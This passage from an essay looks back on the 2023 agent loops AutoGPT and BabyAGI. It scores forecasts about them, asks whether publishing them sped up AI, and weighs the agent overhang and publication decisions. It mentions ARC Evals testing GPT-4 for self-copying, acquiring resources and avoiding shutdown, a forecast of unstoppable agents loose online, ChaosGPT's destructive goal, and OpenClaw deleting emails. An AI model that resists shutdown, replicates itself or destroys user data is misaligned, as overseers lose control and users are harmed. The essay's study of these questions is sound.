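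Better data is another candidate. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Data improvements were worth a factor of 12, and design improvements a factor of 3.7. Choosing and filtering text takes more ingenuity and labour than chips. But Patel and Han warned that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that the main value of the newer designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

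MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the most extreme estimate, that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. That would be far faster than training budgets have grown. However, developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but could not have existed without that model.

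AutoGPT's wait is therefore weak evidence that compute matters more than ideas. Up to the middle of 2025, new training methods probably did more than larger training runs to make agent loops useful. But one programmer couldn't try these methods over a weekend, because they required a strong pretrained model and a great deal of compute for experiments. Very few organisations had both.

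## Could the wait have been foreseen, and did publishing the loops early speed up AI?

At least one writer foresaw most of the wait. In April 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *On AutoGPT*, an issue of his AI newsletter, what the program had accomplished, and answered, "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He conceded that some people found AutoGPT good for market research, but the successes he saw were mostly things that GPT-4 or the Bing chatbot could do anyway, perhaps with more prodding. A huge number of people were excited about the program, but hardly any of them were showing results.

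### Scoring the forecasts

Mowshowitz made a long list of predictions, apologised for leaving most of them undated, and expected to change his mind about many of them by the end of May. The most important ones have done well:

| Forecast, April 2023 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents would stay "severely limited" in the short term | AutoGPT answered 4.7% of GAIA's questions that November | Right |
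| Narrower agents with more human checking would succeed first | Coding agents became useful first | Right |
| The next generation of models would make agents much more robust | GPT-5's time horizon was over two hours, against GPT-4's five minutes | Right, after more than two years |
| Tinkering would bring several large jumps, even without better models | Seven months later AutoGPT was barely ahead of GPT-4 alone | Mostly wrong |
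| Economic impact would begin with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that took too long | Agents could do short programming jobs in 2024 and hour-long ones in early 2025 | A bit early |
| By the end of 2023, some agents would be loose on the internet with no way to shut them down | No well-known case | Apparently wrong |
| Online worlds full of AI characters would be popular by 2024 and make virtual reality much more popular | Hobbyists built some, but none was a big hit | Wrong |

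Mowshowitz's worst mistake about the agents themselves was expecting too much from tinkering. He called getting caught in a loop "easy enough to fix", but stopping the repetition didn't give the model a better next step. He also reasoned that once an agent could reliably complete a subtask, programmers could combine such subtasks into larger ones, and then combine those. The reasoning was sound, but the 2023 agents weren't reliable enough at the lowest-level subtasks for programmers to build on them.

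He did better when he tied his forecast to a model instead of a date. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the same month that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of about an hour. GPT-4.5 was worse at long tasks than o1, so he had roughly the right generation of models but not the right kind of training.

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, was more optimistic about what the loops could do and more frightened by it. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, also from April 2023, he predicted that the loops would make the underlying model effectively much more intelligent, and that within a year the internet would be full of bots thinking up things to do and doing them. He acknowledged that the existing programs were limited and error-prone, but BabyAGI had taken only about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code, so he thought improving it might be easy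 too.

That inference was the weak point. How quickly a program can be written is good evidence of whether other people can copy it, but very weak evidence of how often the model inside it will choose the right action.

Herd reviewed his forecast after OpenAI released o1 and found that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. He said this was mainly because models needed special training before they could reason well step by step, and because agents were bad at reading web pages until they could see them as images. He had also expected developers to put more effort into agents and less into models. His first reason fits the later evidence on reasoning training well.

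Professional developers were also too optimistic, though less so. In July 2023 Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, carried a Reuters report in which five of them expected reliable agents for narrow work such as coding and marketing to be on sale within a year. Eight developers told Reuters that the agents of the time were only proofs of concept, which often froze or made nonsensical suggestions. By July 2024 agents were becoming useful for short programming jobs, but they were hardly reliable.

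Sarah Constantin was the most sceptical. She argued in *Why I am not an AI doomer* that an AI able to pursue its own goals in the world was more than ten years away. She thought it would need a model of cause and effect to predict the results of its actions, and would have to keep the same goal when its way of describing the world changed. A chess program trained on one board notation generally can't play from another. She thought nobody knew how to build machines that "pursue goals coherently and persistently".

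Her forecast was about artificial general intelligence, not useful assistants, and its deadline is still years away. But her argument looks weaker now that agents pursue a goal persistently enough to work on a software project for a day. It still has some force, because agents can lose an instruction in the middle of a job, as OpenClaw did when it started deleting emails.

Mowshowitz reported that Constantin also thought there was little money in solving these problems, and he was confident that she was wrong. He was right about that but less right about the solution. He expected the missing persistence to come from years of tinkering with the software around the model. One reader of Constantin's essay came closer by suggesting that AIs could learn cause and effect by practising in video games, where they can act and see what happens. Agentic reinforcement learning is much like that, with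 programming tasks in place of games.

### The evidence that should have counted most

The best warning came out before AutoGPT, in the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ARC Evals had put an early version of the model in a loop where it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. Beth Barnes, who led the group, said in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that they turned a model into an agent with "a small amount of code". They found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. Those goals were much harder than finding a recipe, and ARC Evals did not train the model specifically for them. Still, anyone who read the system card knew that a competent team had already tried a similar idea, with poor results.

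The lack of reported results was good evidence too. AutoGPT had 50,278 stars on 13 April. Suppose that one in fifty of the people who starred it tried it on five real jobs each. Even a 10% success rate across those roughly 5,000 attempts would have produced 500 successes, and some of those users would surely have posted about them. These numbers are invented, and most people don't write up everyday tasks, but a program with so many fans and so few reported results was probably not working very well.

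Neither of these could show whether better models would help. That evidence arrived in June, when GPT-4 won 65 household games in AutoGPT's loop and GPT-3.5 won ten. A forecaster who had all three pieces of evidence could have predicted that the agents would mostly fail with GPT-4 and improve a lot with its successors. It was much harder to predict when they would improve, because a wait of one year or five would have fitted everything known in the summer of 2023.

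Demonstration videos and GitHub stars should have counted for very little. They showed that people wanted such a program, which nobody doubted.

### How replaceable was the idea?

If Richards and Nakajima had kept their programs to themselves, other people would have released something similar very soon. The papers in this list carry the dates when their authors first posted them:

| Date | Work | What it did |
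|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT, from OpenAI | Answered questions by searching and reading the web |
| Autumn 2022 | ACT-1 and natbot | Used a language model to operate a web browser |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Alternated written reasoning with actions |
| 14 March 2023 | ARC Evals' agent, in the GPT-4 system card | Ran code and delegated to copies of itself |
| 20 March | Reflexion | Wrote down lessons from failed attempts and tried again |
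| 23 March | ChatGPT plugins, from OpenAI | Let ChatGPT call outside services |
| 28 March | BabyAGI | Wrote and reordered its own task list |
| 30 March | AutoGPT | Pursued any goal the user typed, with tools |
| 30 March | HuggingGPT | Split a request into tasks for other AI models |
| 31 March | CAMEL | Had two chat models work through a task by instructing each other |
| 7 April | Generative Agents | Ran 25 characters who remembered, reflected and planned in a simulated town |

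Eight of these appeared within 24 days because many people now had a cheap model that was just about good enough to be worth putting in a loop. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to programmers on 1 March at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 followed two weeks later. The seven besides AutoGPT weren't copies of it, since four came out before it and research papers usually take longer than a week to produce.

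Chain-of-thought prompting has a similar history. Several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, long before it became a standard technique. It spread slowly at first, probably because few people had access to the model and the trick didn't work very well yet.

The projects in the table differ in important ways, so they don't prove that somebody else would have written AutoGPT. BabyAGI came closest, since it was also free and took any goal, but the published version only wrote text about its tasks. All the parts were public, though, and LangChain had already popularised agents among programmers, according to Sequoia Capital. I guess that without AutoGPT, a similar program would have appeared a few weeks later, although AutoGPT's fame was more of an accident. OpenAI would probably have taken much longer to release an equivalent. Div Garg, an agent developer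 whom OpenAI had briefed, told Reuters that the company was wary of releasing an open-ended agent before it fully understood the problems.

### Did the wave speed up AI?

Investment is the easiest effect to document, and the sums clearly connected to the early loops were small. Significant Gravitas raised $12 million to develop AutoGPT. Carrier Management reported that Google Ventures led a $2 million round in May 2023 for Cognosys, which was building agents for office work. The same article reported at least 100 serious attempts to commercialise agents and described an investor who had to fight for a place in one start-up's funding round.

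The largest sums are harder to connect to AutoGPT. Adept had already raised its $415 million by mid-April, when AutoGPT was two weeks old. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June, but it was building its own personal assistant and had previously raised $225 million. Reuters attributed the rush mostly to GPT-4 and mentioned AutoGPT and BabyAGI as early demonstrations. Those demonstrations may have made investors keener, but nobody has measured by how much.

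There is even less evidence about whether the loops drew talent into agent research. Edward Grefenstette joined Google DeepMind in June 2023 to develop general agents, and four people briefed on OpenAI's plans said the company was very interested in them. But OpenAI had built WebGPT in 2021, so its interest was not new. Many hobbyists learned to build agents that spring, but nobody knows how many went on to do research they wouldn't otherwise have done.

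The wave had a more visible effect on benchmarks. GAIA included AutoGPT among the few systems it tested. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, called for new tests of agents on difficult real-world work. It named AutoGPT and BabyAGI among its examples, but said the impact of agents had been "limited so far". The call closed in July 2024, after about $25 million in grants, according to the funder, now called Coefficient Giving.

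Open Philanthropy refused to fund better agent designs such as ReAct and Reflexion because it wanted to measure agents without improving them, which is hard in practice. One grant, of $1,045,620, went to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who had also helped develop ReAct and SWE-agent. A good benchmark gives developers a target, and a test that software can mark may also suggest tasks for reinforcement learning. So safety funding may have sped up agents a little. AutoGPT was only partly responsible, since Open Philanthropy's call for proposals opened with the rapid progress of models like GPT-4 and cited ARC Evals' tests as an example of what it wanted.

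If the wave of agents improved the models themselves, it most plausibly did so through tool calling. OpenAI released function calling in June 2023, about eleven weeks after AutoGPT. Thousands of programmers had spent those weeks repairing broken JSON, and OpenAI must have noticed. But OpenAI had announced ChatGPT plugins a week before AutoGPT's release, so it was already working on models that call tools. Programmers' complaints might have brought function calling forward by a few weeks, but this is conjecture.

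The 2023 wave probably had a small effect on when agents became useful. The main obstacle was the need for better models, which only a few companies could train. The successful loops of 2025 didn't depend on AutoGPT's code, and one of them was a single line of code. The strongest counterargument is that attention can change a company's priorities without leaving any public trace. Chen suggested in 2023 that the popularity of agents had probably done more to spread fear about AI than to speed up progress, and nothing since then clearly contradicts that.

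### The agent overhang

Even if publishing the loops sped up AI, it may have been good for safety. Mowshowitz argued this in April 2023, using the idea of an *agent overhang*. An overhang builds up when models improve but nobody has written the software that would let them act. Once somebody does, a very capable agent appears all at once.

He would have preferred that people use language models only as tools for answering questions. But AutoGPT had just shown that people would turn any model into an agent as soon as they could, and ChaosGPT had shown that some would immediately give it the worst goal they could think of. He concluded that people should build agents while the models were weak, because agents would then improve gradually and their early failures would act as "fire alarms" that made people take precautions.

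If nobody had put a language model in a loop until February 2026, the first agent might have run on Claude Opus 4.6. By METR's figures, its time horizon might then have been about twelve hours instead of five minutes, and governments and companies would have had no practice with anything in between.

That example exaggerates the danger, because developers trained the later models inside agent loops. If nobody had built agents, that training would not have happened, and a model released in 2026 would have been a much worse agent. The overhang argument is stronger for abilities that models pick up anyway, from pretraining or from learning to reason, than for skills that come from practice as an agent.

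The 2023 experiments also suggest that the overhang in GPT-4 was modest. Better scaffolds brought some gains on ARC Evals' tasks and on SWE-bench, but the GPT-4 models still completed fewer than half the tasks. This was reassuring, and people could learn it only by running such experiments.

There is another version of the argument that is about time instead of surprise. Easy improvements that programmers find today won't be left for them to find later, when more money is chasing them. Say that publishing a technique speeds up agents by one day now, and slows later progress by c days because the technique has already been used. If a day for safety work later is worth v days now, publishing gains time overall when

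c × v > 1

A day could well be worth more later, because researchers would have more capable systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. With c = 0.5 and v = 2, the effects cancel exactly. If c is 0.8 instead, publishing comes out ahead. Nobody knows either number, and a small change in one can reverse the answer, so this is more useful for finding out where people disagree than for calculating the net effect.

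Some people went further and argued that loops around language models were an unusually safe kind of AI. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini urged researchers to prioritize them. One reason, given in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, is that such agents take their goals and reason about them in English, so people can read what they are planning.

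Critics replied in 2023 that developers would soon train agents directly on long tasks, and that people would find the results harder to check. This is roughly what happened. Reasoning models still write out their thoughts, so the safety benefit hasn't disappeared. But it came partly from AutoGPT's design, which used small steps that a person could follow, and a different method later made agents work.

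### The case against open release

A loop is harmless while the model is weak, but the code stays public, and anyone can later connect it to a better model by changing a setting. By then many people may know how to use it, and they may have tools and instructions that nobody can take back. *Agentic Mess*, a fictional account of an AI catastrophe, starts this way, with open-source developers improving programs like AutoGPT and BabyAGI until a network of specialised agents emerges.

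OpenAI could stop an AutoGPT agent that ran on GPT-4 by cutting off its access to the model, but a developer can't cut off access to a model that someone has already downloaded. Publishing a loop therefore becomes riskier as downloadable models improve, even if the loop never changes.

Early warnings may not work well either. People could have concluded from AutoGPT's failures that agents were a joke, which would have left them less prepared for the ones that worked. Mowshowitz himself expected companies to respond to alarming test results by adding some safeguards, changing their standards and releasing the model anyway.

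These objections are reasonable, though they would be stronger if AutoGPT had been hard to invent. Keeping it private might have delayed the spread of agent loops by a few weeks, but it would not have kept them secret until 2025. Releasing it early gave testers nearly two years to study weak agents before strong ones arrived. I think the benefit outweighed the harm of spreading the loops sooner, but ARC Evals could have provided some of the benefit without a public craze.

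### Deciding whether to publish

A safety researcher with an easy-to-build technique that doesn't work yet should therefore first estimate how soon someone else will find it. If it will take only weeks, keeping quiet achieves very little, and publishing gives other people time to prepare. Some safety researchers saw programs like AutoGPT coming in early 2023, but many of their colleagues were surprised.

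If nobody else is close to finding the technique, the decision is much harder. The overhang argument supports early release of techniques that better models will make powerful, but these are also the techniques critics most want to keep private. Releasing one makes sense if others will find it before it becomes dangerous, because people then get the warning with little added risk. If they won't, secrecy could delay the danger, and the researcher would do better to tell a few model developers and testers privately.

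Testing the technique on more than one generation of model also helps. The technique is probably safe to describe if the gain stays small on every model, but if the gain grows quickly, as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in AutoGPT's loop, the next model may make the agent work even if the current agent is useless.

The researcher also doesn't have to publish everything. Other people need the success rates, the kinds of failure and the trend across models to make forecasts, but this information is less useful for building a better agent than working code would be. When ARC Evals first reported its results in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

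Before its call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy sent a survey to 47 experienced people who worked on AI risk. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the project would do more good than harm or leaned that way, and one leaned the other way. The survey came from a major funder and wasn't anonymous, which may have discouraged objections. But asking first is a sensible precaution for any researcher, because one person can publish a technique even if nine others who have it decide to keep it private.
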